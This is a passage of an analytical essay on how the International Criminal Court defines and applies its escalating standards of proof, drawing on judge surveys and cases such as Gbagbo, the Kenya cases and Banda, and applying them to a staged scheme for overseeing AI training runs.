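The averages rose in the expected order, but individual answers varied widely, and one judge had never heard of "reasonable suspicion". Answers for "probable cause", which American police need for an arrest, ranged from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. The American phrase closest to the ICC's arrest standard is "reasonable cause to believe". Of the 166 judges who put a number on it, 64 chose about 30 per cent or less and 70 chose about 50 per cent or more. The Supreme Court treats "reasonable cause" and "probable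 cause" as the same thing, but the judges' average for "reasonable cause" was four percentage points lower.

A later survey, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), covered 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who attended training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table shows the survey's results beside McCauliff's. The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average.

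| American standard | A typical use | Average, McCauliff | Average, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation, same survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping and frisking someone | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 45% | 50% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Winning an ordinary civil claim | 55% | 54% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | Not asked | 55% | 17.6 |
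| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending someone's parental rights | 75% | 73% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction | 90% | 90% | 7.0 |

The judges agreed fairly well about conviction and ordinary civil claims, and poorly about suspicion, arrest and pre-trial detention. If the answers follow a bell curve and two judges are picked at random, the first judge's figure for "reasonable suspicion" would be higher than the second's figure for "probable cause" about two times in five. The first judge's figure for "clear and convincing evidence" would be higher than the second's figure for "beyond reasonable doubt" only about one time in ten. So the objection is much stronger against the lower thresholds than against the highest one.

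The word "substantial" does not seem to make the thresholds easier to tell apart. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held that "substantial probability" is meaningfully higher than probable cause, but the judges in the later survey put it only about six points higher on average, with a standard deviation three times that size.

People without legal training separate the standards even less. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared judges with 69 jurors who had taken part in mock deliberations. On a ten-point scale, the judges averaged 8.9 for reasonable doubt and 6.1 for the civil standard. The jurors averaged 7.9 and 7.3, so they required only slightly more proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim.

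Surveys only record what people say about a standard, so experimenters have also varied the instructions in mock trials. The review in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* covers several such studies:

- Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) found that students reached the same verdicts whichever legal definition they heard. When the researchers replaced the words with 51, 71 or 91 per cent, the higher figures led to fewer verdicts against the defendant.
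- Kerr and colleagues (1976), with 645 students, did find that a stricter definition of reasonable doubt reduced convictions. But the students understood the concept poorly, and more of their juries failed to agree.
- Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996) put 480 adults eligible for jury service into six-person juries. On average these people thought the prosecution had to make guilt only 61 per cent likely.

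None of the people surveyed were ICC judges. The American judges shared a language, a legal training and a body of precedent, while ICC judges come from many legal systems, which is a reason to expect more disagreement at the Court. But panels make most of the Court's important decisions. If three judges each vote by their own standard, the middle one decides the outcome, and that alone would cut the spread by about a third. ICC judges also deliberate together and write reasons. And a percentage given on a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what the same judge does in a real case, as several of McCauliff's respondents complained. The surveys are decent evidence that experienced judges interpret phrases of this kind very differently, but they are no evidence that "reasonable grounds" means 40 per cent at the ICC.

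### Order without distance

One reply is that a court can put the standards in order without measuring them. The judges McCauliff surveyed agreed much better on ranks than on percentages. On a scale from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest), "beyond reasonable doubt" averaged 8.85 and "reasonable suspicion" averaged 1.26. The judges had more trouble in the middle, where several phrases received similar ranks. She concluded that extra standards only produce more phrases at the same point on the scale.

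Knowing which threshold is higher is also enough to catch some mistakes. In the Al Bashir appeal, the judges could see, without knowing exactly what "reasonable grounds" meant, that the Pre-Trial Chamber had applied the test for conviction.

People seem to understand a standard of proof better when they can compare it with others. McCauliff describes an American civil trial, *Larson v. Jo Ann Cab Corp.*, in which the judge gave a long and obscure instruction on the standard of proof. The jurors then asked whether they had to be sure "beyond the shadow of a doubt". They had heard of the criminal standard and could not tell whether it applied to them. She suggests that judges might define the lower standards by comparing them with the others. The ICC's judges already do much of this when they explain that a warrant requires less proof than a trial does.

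The reply has limits. In 1978 Judge Jack Weinstein surveyed his colleagues on a federal court in New York, and one of the ten put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 85, although the second is meant to be the higher standard. Also, most arguments at the Court are about whether the evidence reaches a particular step, and knowing that the next step is higher does not settle them.

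### Probable and complete

The critics also assume that a standard of proof measures only the probability that the claim is true. The philosopher Susan Haack disagrees in *The Embedded Epistemologist*, arguing that legal degrees of proof are degrees of "rational credibility or warrant" and concern how well the evidence supports the claim. Her example is a juror who is certain of the defendant's guilt because of something he or she learned outside the courtroom. That juror must still vote to acquit.

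Once the evidence itself is what counts, its completeness matters too. Suppose prosecutors say a militia commander ordered an attack on a village. In the first version of the case, they have one witness, who said in a telephone interview that she heard the order. Nobody has looked for radio logs, questioned the other fighters or asked the commander for his account. A careful judge might put the probability that he gave the order at 70 per cent.

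In the second version, investigators have spent two years on the case. They have the logs, forty interviews and the commander's answer, and his lawyers have cross-examined the main witnesses. Most of the evidence points to the commander, but some points to his deputy. The judge again arrives at 70 per cent.

The two files support the same probability, but they justify different decisions. If it turns out that someone paid the telephone witness, the first case fails, while the second would survive the loss of any one witness. The first file is a good reason to investigate and perhaps to arrest, but a bad basis for any decision that is hard to reverse, because obvious enquiries could easily change the conclusion. The second file will probably never get much better, but 70 per cent is still too low for a conviction, however complete the evidence is.

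Something similar happened with the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group in eastern Congo. In September 2010, ICC judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the group had a policy of attacking civilians. Hall and Ryngaert note in their commentary that judges considered the same question in July 2012, for a warrant against another suspect. The record was considerably larger by then but gave weaker support for the finding, and under the same threshold the judges no longer found such a policy "reasonably tenable".

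Much of the difference between the Court's thresholds lies in this second dimension. The one-sided summary behind a warrant is far less complete than the tested evidence behind a verdict, so the thresholds can differ greatly in practice even if nobody can say how far apart their wordings are. That difference comes from the procedure, so a body that copied the four phrases without the hearings, disclosure and cross-examination would have much less separation between its thresholds than the Court has.

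### What an appeal can correct

Defenders can also point out that vague standards are common in law, where courts refine them case by case and higher courts can correct a judge's mistakes. Many American judges decline to define reasonable doubt at all. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite the Supreme Court's 1954 observation that attempts to explain the term do not usually make it clearer to jurors.

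An appeal can correct the wrong standard when the error is visible, as it was when the judges who refused the genocide charge wrote down the test they were using. If a judge recites the correct phrase but privately requires more proof, there is little to appeal. Appeals judges also leave some disputes undecided. The Prosecutor challenged the Comoros ruling, calling the legal standard a matter of "near-constitutional importance", but in November 2015 a majority of the Appeals Chamber dismissed her appeal as inadmissible without ruling on which standard was right.

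### Words, numbers or lists

A rule-maker who finds words too vague could write percentages instead. The mock trials suggest that numbers do change decisions, but a percentage is less precise than it looks. Martin and Schum, in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof: A Likelihood Ratio Approach*, point out that the evidence needed to reach a given level of certainty depends on what the decision-maker believed beforehand. The standard formula is:

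odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying a judge's starting odds by this strength gives the final odds. Certainty of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, so a judge who starts at even odds needs evidence of strength 9. A judge who starts at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99, needs evidence of strength 891. Both judges apply the same 90 per cent threshold, but the second needs evidence 99 times as strong. The formula also does not account for whether anybody looked for the missing radio logs.

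Comparing numbers can also mislead when they measure different things. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a robbery finding that rested on one eyewitness, who had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority compared her rating with the figures judges had given for reasonable doubt in Simon and Mahan's survey, while the dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold". But a witness's confidence is not the probability of guilt, since confident witnesses are sometimes wrong.

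A third choice is to list the evidence that each step requires, such as two independent sources, an inspection of the site and a reply from the accused. A list specifies how complete the evidence must be, which words and percentages do not, and anyone can check whether an item is there. But a judge cannot use it to determine whether the evidence is convincing. Whoever controls a required item could also block the decision by withholding it, so the drafters would need a rule for that case.

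A threshold can be stated in both words and numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns percentages to its verbal terms, with "very likely" meaning more than 90 per cent. When Budescu, Por and Broomell tested 556 members of the public, readers took the phrase to mean between 65 and 75 per cent. They understood best when they saw the words and the numbers together.

For most purposes, the sensible design is probably a few widely spaced verbal standards, each with a short list of checks that must come first. A treaty can use numbers for things that can be counted, such as how many undeclared chips justify an inspection. But whether a company meant to hide the chips is a matter of judgment, and writing "70 per cent" in the treaty would not make inspectors any more likely to agree on the answer.

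## The dispute over how much proof should send a case to trial

To send a suspect to trial, judges must find that the evidence meets the Court's third threshold, "substantial grounds to believe". Before anyone has cross-examined the witnesses, they have to decide whether the case is strong enough to justify years of proceedings and usually years of detention. Some critics say that weak cases get through because the defence has no real means of testing the evidence. Others say that the judges examine the evidence at such length that the hearing has become a slow trial before the trial. Any scheme with a middle step between suspicion and proof, including one for pausing AI training runs, is open to both complaints.

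### Confirm, decline or adjourn

Article 61 of the Statute requires a hearing within a reasonable time after a suspect reaches the Court. The Prosecutor must set out the charges at least 30 days beforehand but need not call any witnesses. The judges have 60 days from the end of the hearing to issue a written decision, according to UBC's *ICC Concludes Confirmation of Charges Hearing in Kony Case* (2025). Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, was absent from that hearing. The Statute allows this when a suspect has fled, but the Court cannot try Kony until he appears.

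The judges can confirm a charge, decline it or adjourn. They may adjourn because they want more evidence on a particular charge, or because the evidence seems to show a different crime from the one charged. They used the second ground in 2009 against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They suggested that the Prosecutor charge him as a commander who had failed to control his troops. The Prosecutor did so, and the judges confirmed five counts on that basis.

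The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had no such hearing. A single judge read the indictment and supporting papers and approved or rejected the charges without hearing from the defence.

#### What "substantial grounds" means

The Court first defined "substantial grounds" in January 2007, when it sent Thomas Lubanga to trial. The judges looked to the European Court of Human Rights, which uses that phrase when someone resists extradition to a country where he may face torture. They required "concrete and tangible proof" showing a clear line of reasoning behind the Prosecutor's specific allegations. *Proactive Gatekeepers* (Courtney and Kaoutzanis, 2015) points out that later chambers have repeated the formula.

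Under the formula, a plausible theory is not concrete proof, and a Prosecutor who delivers boxes of documents without connecting them to each allegation has not shown a line of reasoning. But the formula leaves open how far the judges should believe the evidence.

The Appeals Chamber considered that question in the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of the FDLR, the Rwandan armed group in eastern Congo. In 2010, judges had found reasonable grounds for his arrest. In December 2011, a majority refused to send him to trial, and the Court released him. The Prosecutor appealed, arguing that pre-trial judges should largely accept the Prosecution's evidence and leave contradictions and doubts about witnesses to be resolved at trial.

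The Appeals Chamber disagreed on 30 May 2012. It held that judges at this stage may weigh ambiguities, contradictions and doubts about credibility, because otherwise a case could go to trial on evidence too confused to meet the threshold. But it added that their conclusions "will necessarily be presumptive", since they mostly read witnesses' evidence rather than hear it in person. They should therefore take great care when deciding whether a witness is credible.

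In practice, this lets judges reject a witness whose statements contradict each other, but gives them little chance of catching one who lies consistently.

### Anonymous witnesses in the El Hishri case

Judges restated all of this in the ICC's *Decision on confirmation of the charges* (2026), issued on 16 July in the case of Khaled Mohamed Ali El Hishri. The Prosecution alleges that he was a leader of Mitiga Prison in Tripoli and that members of an armed group tortured, raped, enslaved and murdered detainees there between 2014 and 2020. Germany arrested him in July 2025 and surrendered him that December. The judges held a three-day confirmation hearing in May 2026 and sent him to trial eight weeks later.

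The judges described confirmation as protection against "wrongful and unfounded accusations" and said that only people facing charges that go "beyond mere theory or suspicion" should have to stand trial. The judges applied the Lubanga test and both parts of the Mbarushimana ruling.

The main dispute was over witnesses whose names the defence did not know. The Prosecution's case rested on the accounts of 63 people, 47 of them former detainees. The judges had allowed the Prosecution to withhold the identities of many of them, 17 in a single order, and to submit some accounts only as anonymous summaries. The defence complained that it could not investigate most of the witnesses, and called the result "indistinguishable from secret proceedings". It said that without knowing who the witnesses were or when the prison had held them, it could not tell whether El Hishri had an alibi, or whether a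 given detention was connected to an armed conflict, as the war crimes charges require.

The judges rejected this. For each witness, they had asked whether there was an objective risk and whether anonymity was necessary and proportionate. They had then considered the combined effect of all the orders, and found that the impact on the defence was "not insignificant" but did not make the process unfair. The anonymity is also temporary. The Prosecution must keep checking whether it can disclose more, and must prepare the witnesses for the defence to learn their names. The judges also stated that none of their conclusions rested solely on anonymous evidence.

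Earlier judges had enforced that last limit in 2012, when they declined to confirm charges against Henry Kosgey, a Kenyan politician, because the Prosecution had only uncorroborated anonymous statements against him, as Courtney and Kaoutzanis recount. But the limit is narrow. One named witness and twenty anonymous ones would satisfy it, and the defence could not find out whether the twenty had seen the events or were repeating the same rumour.

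The judges also struggled to keep their conclusions presumptive. When the defence pointed to two contradictions in the documents, the judges answered that an "overwhelming volume of credible and consistent evidence" supported the Prosecution on those points, although nobody had yet cross-examined any of the people who gave that evidence.

### The complaint that the defence cannot test the evidence

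Mylène Dimitri, who has been lead defence counsel at the ICC and spent years at the Rwanda tribunal, argues against the hearing in *Defending before the International Criminal Court*, an interview for the Public International Law and Policy Group (PILPG). She calls it "performative rather than substantive". In her view, it is a bad copy of a stage that works in countries with a civil law tradition, such as France, where an investigating judge questions witnesses and gathers evidence for both sides before deciding whether a case should go to trial. Negotiators from such countries wanted a similar stage at the ICC, but the Court's pre-trial judges make that decision without investigating. They do not question witnesses, the defence may not cross-examine witnesses, and everyone works from statements that the Prosecution's investigators wrote up.

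Redactions make this worse. If a witness says he was a child soldier and the Prosecution has blacked out his relatives' names to protect them, the defence cannot find out where he went to school, when he was born or whether he belonged to an armed group. If another witness says a neighbour saw soldiers burn his house and the neighbour's name is blacked out, the defence cannot ask the neighbour about it. Dimitri says that her teams at the Rwanda tribunal received nearly everything unredacted and could start checking at once.

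She is an advocate for one side, but the El Hishri judges accepted part of her point, that anonymity had hampered the defence. The best counterargument is that the ICC often investigates people whose allies still hold power near the witnesses, so a court that revealed every name a year before trial would probably have fewer witnesses when the trial began.

Requiring more proof at this stage would not solve this particular problem. Judges who cannot hear the witnesses can only ask for more written evidence, and five people coached to tell the same false story would supply it. The defence lacks a way to test the evidence. The Court could provide some of that testing without a full trial, for instance by having the judges question two or three decisive witnesses themselves, in private if necessary.

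### The complaint that the hearing has become a trial

*The Confirmation of Charges Process at the International Criminal Court*, published in October 2015 by the War Crimes Research Office at American University in Washington, makes the opposite complaint most fully. It reviewed the Court's first twelve confirmation hearings. Decisions came an average of more than fourteen months after the suspect's first appearance. The quickest took more than seven months and the slowest more than two and a half years. Appeals, the appointment of new judges and fresh arguments about disclosure then delayed trial further.

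The hearing spared some people a trial, which counts in its favour, but the War Crimes Research Office argues that the cases the judges threw out were so weak that a much shorter procedure would have caught them too. It adds that a long decision going through the evidence against someone is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

Courtney and Kaoutzanis reviewed every confirmation decision up to April 2014 and found pre-trial judges settling points that they could have left to the trial. The judges decided what state of mind the Statute requires for a crime, how to prove a child soldier's age without a birth certificate, and how much weight to give a witness who had once been a suspect. They also held that a report by a campaigning organisation could not by itself prove that a particular incident took place. By the study's count, fourteen people had faced 82 counts, and the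 judges confirmed 38 of them. But 34 of the 44 rejected counts belonged to the four people whose cases the judges rejected entirely. For the other ten people, the judges rejected only about one count in five.

The War Crimes Research Office proposed to finish the whole confirmation process within 90 days of the first appearance. The Prosecutor would have 30 days to file the charges and evidence, and the defence 30 days to answer in writing. A short hearing would include argument but no testimony. Each side would disclose only the evidence it relied on, and the Prosecutor would protect witnesses by submitting summaries instead of redacted statements. Disclosure of evidence that might help the suspect could wait until after confirmation.

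A decision within three months matters a good deal to a detained suspect. The last part of the proposal is the hardest to accept. The researchers defended it by noting that no case had ever failed at confirmation because of evidence favouring the suspect. This is weaker support than it seems, because such evidence can defeat a case only if the judges see it, and in one of the Kenya cases the Prosecution had failed to hand it over.

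Both camps complain about delay, and Dimitri blames much of it on the confirmation process and redactions. She points out that judges may assess the same evidence three times under three different standards, which is a drawback of any staged scheme. Both sides describe months of argument about what the defence may see and very little time spent on whether the witnesses are telling the truth, but they disagree about whether to shorten the procedure or improve it.

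The Court has moved some way towards the first. Lubanga's hearing lasted almost three weeks, and El Hishri's lasted three days. The decision confirming the charges against Bemba ran to about 185 pages, while El Hishri's ran to 84. The judges in El Hishri's case chose not to make separate findings of fact, and repeated that confirmation must not become a "mini-trial". Even so, their decision came seven and a half months after his first appearance, which is roughly the pace of the fastest early cases and more than twice the proposed limit. The Independent Expert Review, commissioned by the States Parties and published in September 2020, also raised concerns about slow proceedings.

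### Laurent Gbagbo

Both sides of the dispute can find fault with the case against Laurent Gbagbo. Gbagbo, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, refused to leave office after losing the November 2010 election. About 3,000 people died in the violence that followed. The Prosecution alleged that he and his inner circle had planned to keep him in power by attacking civilians who supported his opponent. He arrived in The Hague on 30 November 2011.

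His confirmation hearing took place in February 2013. On 3 June the judges voted two to one to adjourn it and asked the Prosecutor to look for more evidence. The majority found that the existing evidence did not yet meet the threshold but was not so weak that they had to decline the charges. Much of it was press articles and reports by campaigning organisations, which often repeated what unnamed people had said. The majority thought that a Prosecutor should come to this hearing with the strongest possible case and a largely complete investigation.

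Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi dissented, and she had a good argument from the text of the Statute. Article 61 requires only "sufficient evidence" and expressly allows summaries. The majority, in effect, wanted the file to be complete as well as persuasive, which the "substantial grounds" standard does not obviously require. The War Crimes Research Office also thinks the majority's demand contradicts the Statute.

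On 12 June 2014, after the Prosecution had filed more evidence, the judges confirmed four charges of crimes against humanity, again by majority. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert, who had voted for the adjournment, still thought the evidence too weak. By then Gbagbo had waited two and a half years for a decision.

Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé, a former youth minister, went on trial together in January 2016. The Prosecution presented evidence from 82 witnesses, and the defence then argued that there was no case to answer. On 15 January 2019 two of the three trial judges agreed and acquitted both men without hearing a defence case. They found that the Prosecution had not shown a common plan to commit crimes against civilians, or a policy of attacking them. The Court conditionally released Gbagbo to Belgium on 1 February 2019, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the acquittals by majority on 31 March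 2021.

He had spent seven years and two months in the Court's custody. More than four and a half of those years came after confirmation.

An acquittal does not prove that a confirmation was wrong, because the trial applies a much higher standard, but this one comes closer than most. The judges in 2013 had doubted whether the evidence showed an organised attack on civilians. After two years of testimony, the trial judges found that it did not show a policy behind such an attack, and they saw no need for the defence to reply.

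The adjournment also deserves more criticism than it usually gets. If the judges had declined to confirm the charges in 2013, Gbagbo could have left custody after about eighteen months, and the Prosecutor could have come back later with better evidence. By adjourning, they gave the Prosecution a second attempt while he stayed in detention. When a rule lets judges postpone a decision, someone bears the burden of the delay, and here it was Gbagbo, even though the Prosecution had not yet met the threshold for trial.

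### How the Kenya cases fell apart

In January 2012 judges confirmed charges against four of the six Kenyan suspects and declined to confirm them against Kosgey and Mohammed Hussein Ali, a former police chief. None of the four men's cases reached a verdict.

The case against Francis Muthaura, formerly Kenya's most senior civil servant, was the first to end. Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda withdrew the charges in March 2013, after a key witness took back a crucial part of his evidence and admitted accepting bribes. The next month, trial judges reprimanded the Prosecution for not giving the defence, before the confirmation hearing, an affidavit in which this witness gave a different account of an important meeting. The judges did not send the charges back for a new confirmation decision.

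The same witness had been important in the case against Uhuru Kenyatta, who became Kenya's president in April 2013. Bensouda withdrew those charges in December 2014, saying she could not prove them beyond reasonable doubt. She blamed pressure on witnesses and the Kenyan government's failure to cooperate. Judges formally ended the case on 13 March 2015 and stressed that the Court could still prosecute anyone who had interfered with witnesses, according to the ICC's *Kenyatta case* (2015).

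William Ruto, Kenyatta's deputy, and the broadcaster Joshua Sang did go on trial. In April 2016, after the Prosecution had presented its evidence, two of the three judges stopped the case. The ICC's *Ruto and Sang case* (2016) records that the majority left open the possibility of a new prosecution, at the ICC or in a national court. One judge in the majority, Chile Eboe-Osuji, wanted to declare a mistrial because of witness interference and political meddling.

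These cases are weaker evidence against the threshold than they appear. If a witness is honest in 2012 and takes a bribe in 2013, no standard applied in 2012 would have helped. Muthaura's case is different because the contradictory affidavit already existed. Judges applying the same threshold might have decided differently if the defence had been able to show it to them.

### What happened to everyone else

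Most of the Court's suspects have never reached this stage. In 2025 the Court's website listed about 60 arrest warrants and nine summonses. Around 30 of the people named were still at large, and others had died. Some cases end between the hearing and the decision. Maxime Mokom, accused of crimes in the Central African Republic, spent nineteen months in custody before the Prosecution withdrew the charges in October 2023. His confirmation hearing had begun by then, according to allAfrica's *Maxime Jeoffroy Eli Mokom Gawaka*.

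In a lecture on ICC procedure, Bradfield (2026) counts 26 people who had reached a confirmation decision, and judges confirmed charges against 22 of them. Adding El Hishri, whose charges were also confirmed, brings the total to 23 out of 27 as of 16 July 2026. The table follows those 27 people, with verdicts taken from the Court's published judgments up to the end of 2025. The count excludes people charged only with interfering with witnesses.

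| Outcome | People | Who | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges declined all charges | 4 | Abu Garda, Mbarushimana, Kosgey, Ali | July 2026 |
| Case ended after confirmation without a verdict | 5 | Muthaura, Kenyatta, Ruto, Sang, Banda | July 2026 |
| Died before trial | 1 | Jerbo | October 2013, when judges closed the case |
| Acquitted at trial or on appeal | 4 | Ngudjolo, Bemba, Gbagbo, Blé Goudé | December 2025 |
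| Convicted | 9 | Lubanga, Katanga, Al Mahdi, Ntaganda, Ongwen, Al Hassan, Yekatom, Ngaïssona, Abd-Al-Rahman | December 2025 |
| No verdict by the date of the count | 4 | Said, Kony, Duterte, El Hishri | December 2025 |

Judges have therefore confirmed at least some charges against 85 per cent of the people whose cases they decided. Of the thirteen people whose trials produced a verdict, four (31 per cent) were eventually acquitted. If the five abandoned cases also count as failures, half of the eighteen cases failed.

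These figures do not prove that the threshold is too low. Suppose that every confirmed case had a 70 per cent chance of ending in conviction, which a reasonable judge might well think enough to justify a trial. On average, about four defendants in thirteen would then be acquitted, which is the actual number, even though every confirmation would have been correct. A threshold for trial that is lower than the threshold for conviction should produce some acquittals, and a court with none would probably be refusing trials that it ought to hold.

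Judging where the threshold belongs requires knowing how many guilty people a higher threshold would let go, as well as how many innocent people it would spare, but the Court's records cover only the trials that took place. Nobody knows how a trial of Abu Garda or Mbarushimana, whose charges the judges declined to confirm, would have ended. There are also only thirteen verdicts, so even if they were a random sample, the underlying acquittal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 58 per cent.

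The way a suspect came to the Court also seems to matter. Judges issued summonses instead of warrants to the six Kenyans and three Sudanese rebels, and the Court convicted none of the nine. Perhaps those cases were weaker from the start, or perhaps suspects who remain free are much harder to prosecute, and two of these came to lead a government. The acquittal rate reflects these factors as well as the quality of the judges' decisions. It also leaves out the seven years Gbagbo waited for his acquittal, and that wait may be the better reason to want a stricter test.

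### When the evidence gets weaker

The Court requires more proof at each stage on the assumption that evidence accumulates, but in the case of Abdallah Banda the evidence diminished. Banda commanded a rebel faction in Darfur, and prosecutors accused him of helping to lead an attack on an African Union peacekeeping base at Haskanita on 29 September 2007, which killed twelve peacekeepers. They had first charged another rebel, Bahar Idriss Abu Garda, over the attack. Judges declined to confirm the charges against Abu Garda in February 2010 and later refused the Prosecution permission to appeal, according to UN News' *ICC rejects appeal against dismissal of charges against Darfurian rebel leader* (2010).

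Banda's case looked stronger. Judges unanimously confirmed three war crimes charges on 7 March 2011. Lashkevich (2026) explains in *Withdrawal as Acquittal* that the two sides had agreed on so many facts that only three issues remained: whether the attack was unlawful, whether Banda knew the facts that made it so, and whether the African Union force counted as a peacekeeping mission under the UN Charter. Banda had first come to The Hague voluntarily, but he did not return for his trial. The judges issued a warrant in September 2014 and waited for him to appear.

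While they waited, the Prosecution lost two of its most important witnesses. Radio Dabanga's *ICC drops Abdallah Banda prosecution for alleged 2007 Darfur crimes* reports that prosecutors told the judges one witness, who had described Banda's position in the attacking force and his knowledge of the plan, had engaged in serious dishonesty. They said the other, who had spoken about the purpose of the attack, no longer seemed credible and then stopped cooperating.

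Investigators searched for replacements for years before tracing a witness they believed. But he described attackers hunting for a Sudanese government representative inside the base, which weakened the case by suggesting another explanation for the attack. An internal review in 2023 found no reasonable prospect of conviction, and an outside adviser agreed.

The Prosecution asked to withdraw the charges on 5 October 2023, in a confidential filing that became public only in July 2026, according to JURIST's *ICC prosecutor seeks withdrawal of war crimes charges* (2026). It argued that there were no longer even substantial grounds to believe that Banda was responsible. The judges refused, and refused again in March 2024. Prosecutors interviewed two more people in late 2025 and learned nothing useful. They renewed the request once it seemed that Banda might appear in court after all.

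On 26 June 2026 the judges gave way and allowed the withdrawal, although they found that the Prosecution had not shown that the evidence had deteriorated too far for a trial. *ICC drops war crimes case against fugitive Sudan rebel Abdallah Banda* (Corder, 2026) reports that they allowed it because a trial with "a Prosecutor who refuses to present the case" could not be fair and efficient. The judges said they deplored the Prosecution's position, according to Radio Dabanga's *ICC Trial Chamber terminates case for Sudan war crimes* (2026). They ended the case on 23 July.

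So the Prosecution and the judges applied the same phrase to the same file and reached opposite answers. This may be partly because prosecutors were also asking whether they could win. A believable alternative account of the attack might create a reasonable doubt while still leaving substantial grounds for the charges. A case can remain between those two standards for years, with enough evidence for a trial but not for a conviction.

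Lashkevich calls the outcome a "prosecutorial acquittal" and argues that judges have no real control over a Prosecutor who is determined to drop a case. The label goes too far, because the Prosecution may charge Banda again over the same facts if new evidence emerges, which a final acquittal would forbid. He is mostly right about control. The judges could delay the withdrawal and make prosecutors explain themselves in public, but they could not make them argue a case they no longer believed in. Lawyers for the victims concluded instead that a suspect who stays away long enough may escape trial.

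The Statute provides for regular reviews of whether a suspect's detention is still justified, but not for similar reviews of confirmed charges. The warrant for Banda stood for almost twelve years. For nearly three of those years, the Prosecution had been telling the judges confidentially that it could not prove its case.

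## The case for tying staged AI responses to rising proof

Despite these failures, the Court's basic arrangement is attractive for an agreement on AI training because it lets an overseeing body start looking early, on little evidence, while keeping it from doing much damage until it knows more.

The argument is that a mistaken halt does more harm than a mistaken inquiry. An inquiry takes up some of the developer's staff time, and if the suspicion is wrong, the overseeing body closes the file. A halt keeps thousands of expensive chips from their planned work, lets rivals catch up and delays whatever good the model would have done. As at the Court, officials who needed strong proof before they could ask questions would seldom get that proof. If the evidence needed to ask a question were also enough to halt a run, a rumour could cost a company a lot of money, and its competitors would have a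 reason to spread rumours.

Officials are also more willing to act when they have a mild measure available. If they can only stop a training run, they will hesitate until they are nearly sure, because a mistake would be expensive and public. They have little reason to delay sending a letter that asks for information, and the reply gives them evidence for or against going further.

States may also accept early scrutiny more readily if they know that heavier measures need stronger findings. The Court's history supports this prediction only in part. The offer of judicial review persuaded enough countries to include the Prosecutor's power to act alone in the Rome Statute and create the Court, but the United States, China, Russia and India still have not joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, argues that an AI treaty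 could not be effective without the United States and China.

### What the Court's thresholds would look like

The review by Scholefield and colleagues does not mention the Court's thresholds. The mapping below is an illustration, not a published proposal, and its time limits are only examples. In each row, the overseeing body must find either that the run poses a serious danger or that the developer has seriously breached the agreement.

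| Response | Threshold | Who decides | Evidence required | Developer's right of reply | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Reasonable basis to proceed | The head of the overseeing body | One specific report that someone can check | Written answer within 14 days | Day 60: close the inquiry or ask for an inspection |
| Inspection | Reasonable grounds to believe | A panel of three, independent of the investigators | Two independent sources, or a gap that the developer's answer left unexplained | Can object to the scope, while inspectors secure the records | Day 30: inspectors report to the panel |
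| Pause | Reasonable grounds to believe, and the pause appears necessary | The same panel | Inspection findings or test results; in an emergency, whatever is available | Hearing within three days of the stop | Day 14; the pause ends on day 45 unless the panel finds substantial grounds to extend it |
| Halt | Beyond reasonable doubt, if copied directly | A different panel of five | A complete file, including key tests that a second team has repeated | Full hearing beforehand, with access to the evidence, and an appeal | Every six months, and whenever the developer offers proof that it has met the conditions |

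The staged responses do not match the Court's stages exactly. At the Court, permission to investigate already covers most evidence-gathering, so a strict copy would put inquiry and inspection at the same threshold. Inspection has a higher threshold in the table because inspectors may see trade secrets, and that disclosure cannot be undone. Inspection and pause share a standard of belief, but a pause also requires a finding of necessity. The third threshold, substantial grounds, applies when the panel wants more time. This is meant to prevent a repeat of the adjournment that prolonged Gbagbo's detention.

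Suppose a company declares a training run on 50,000 chips, and power readings suggest that the site is running 80,000. The overseeing body asks why. The company answers that the other chips serve its customers, but customer traffic rises and falls during the day, while the power readings are flat. An engineer at the company also tells the overseeing body that the run is larger than declared. This evidence is enough to justify an inspection, and the inspectors find 78,000 chips working on the one run. A test then suggests that the half-trained model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

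The panel orders a pause because the model would otherwise become more capable while inspectors check the result. If a second team cannot reproduce the result, the pause ends by day 45, but the company still has to answer for the undeclared chips. If the second team reproduces it and the company has no adequate safeguard, the five-member panel considers a halt.

### A pause resembles an arrest

Arresting a suspect and pausing an AI training run both impose a heavy burden before anyone has proved the case, because waiting for proof carries risks. The suspect may flee or threaten witnesses, and the developer may finish the run, copy the model to another country or delete the logs. The decision-maker therefore has to consider what could happen during the wait as well as how strong the evidence is.

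A pause is easier to justify than an arrest in one respect, because a mistaken pause is easier to make up for than years in jail, such as the seven Gbagbo spent there. Engineers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so they can resume a run from roughly where it stopped. The developer mainly loses time and the use of its equipment, and an agreement could provide for compensation if the pause was a mistake.

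The comparison fits less well when nobody has done anything wrong. Even Article 58's preventive ground for arrest requires a suspected past crime, but a developer can follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model. An agreement could make it an offence to continue after a failed test, but inspectors would then have to wait for the developer to refuse to stop. Dropping the requirement of wrongdoing would be simpler, but it would remove a protection, because a company can often use its records to disprove an accusation about the past, while a forecast is much harder to disprove. A firm expiry date on the response would make up for some of this.

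The expiry date also keeps a pause from becoming, in practice, a halt without the stronger evidence a halt requires. Duterte was detained for thirteen months before the confirmation of charges, and a pause that long would outlast most training runs.

### A halt only partly resembles a conviction

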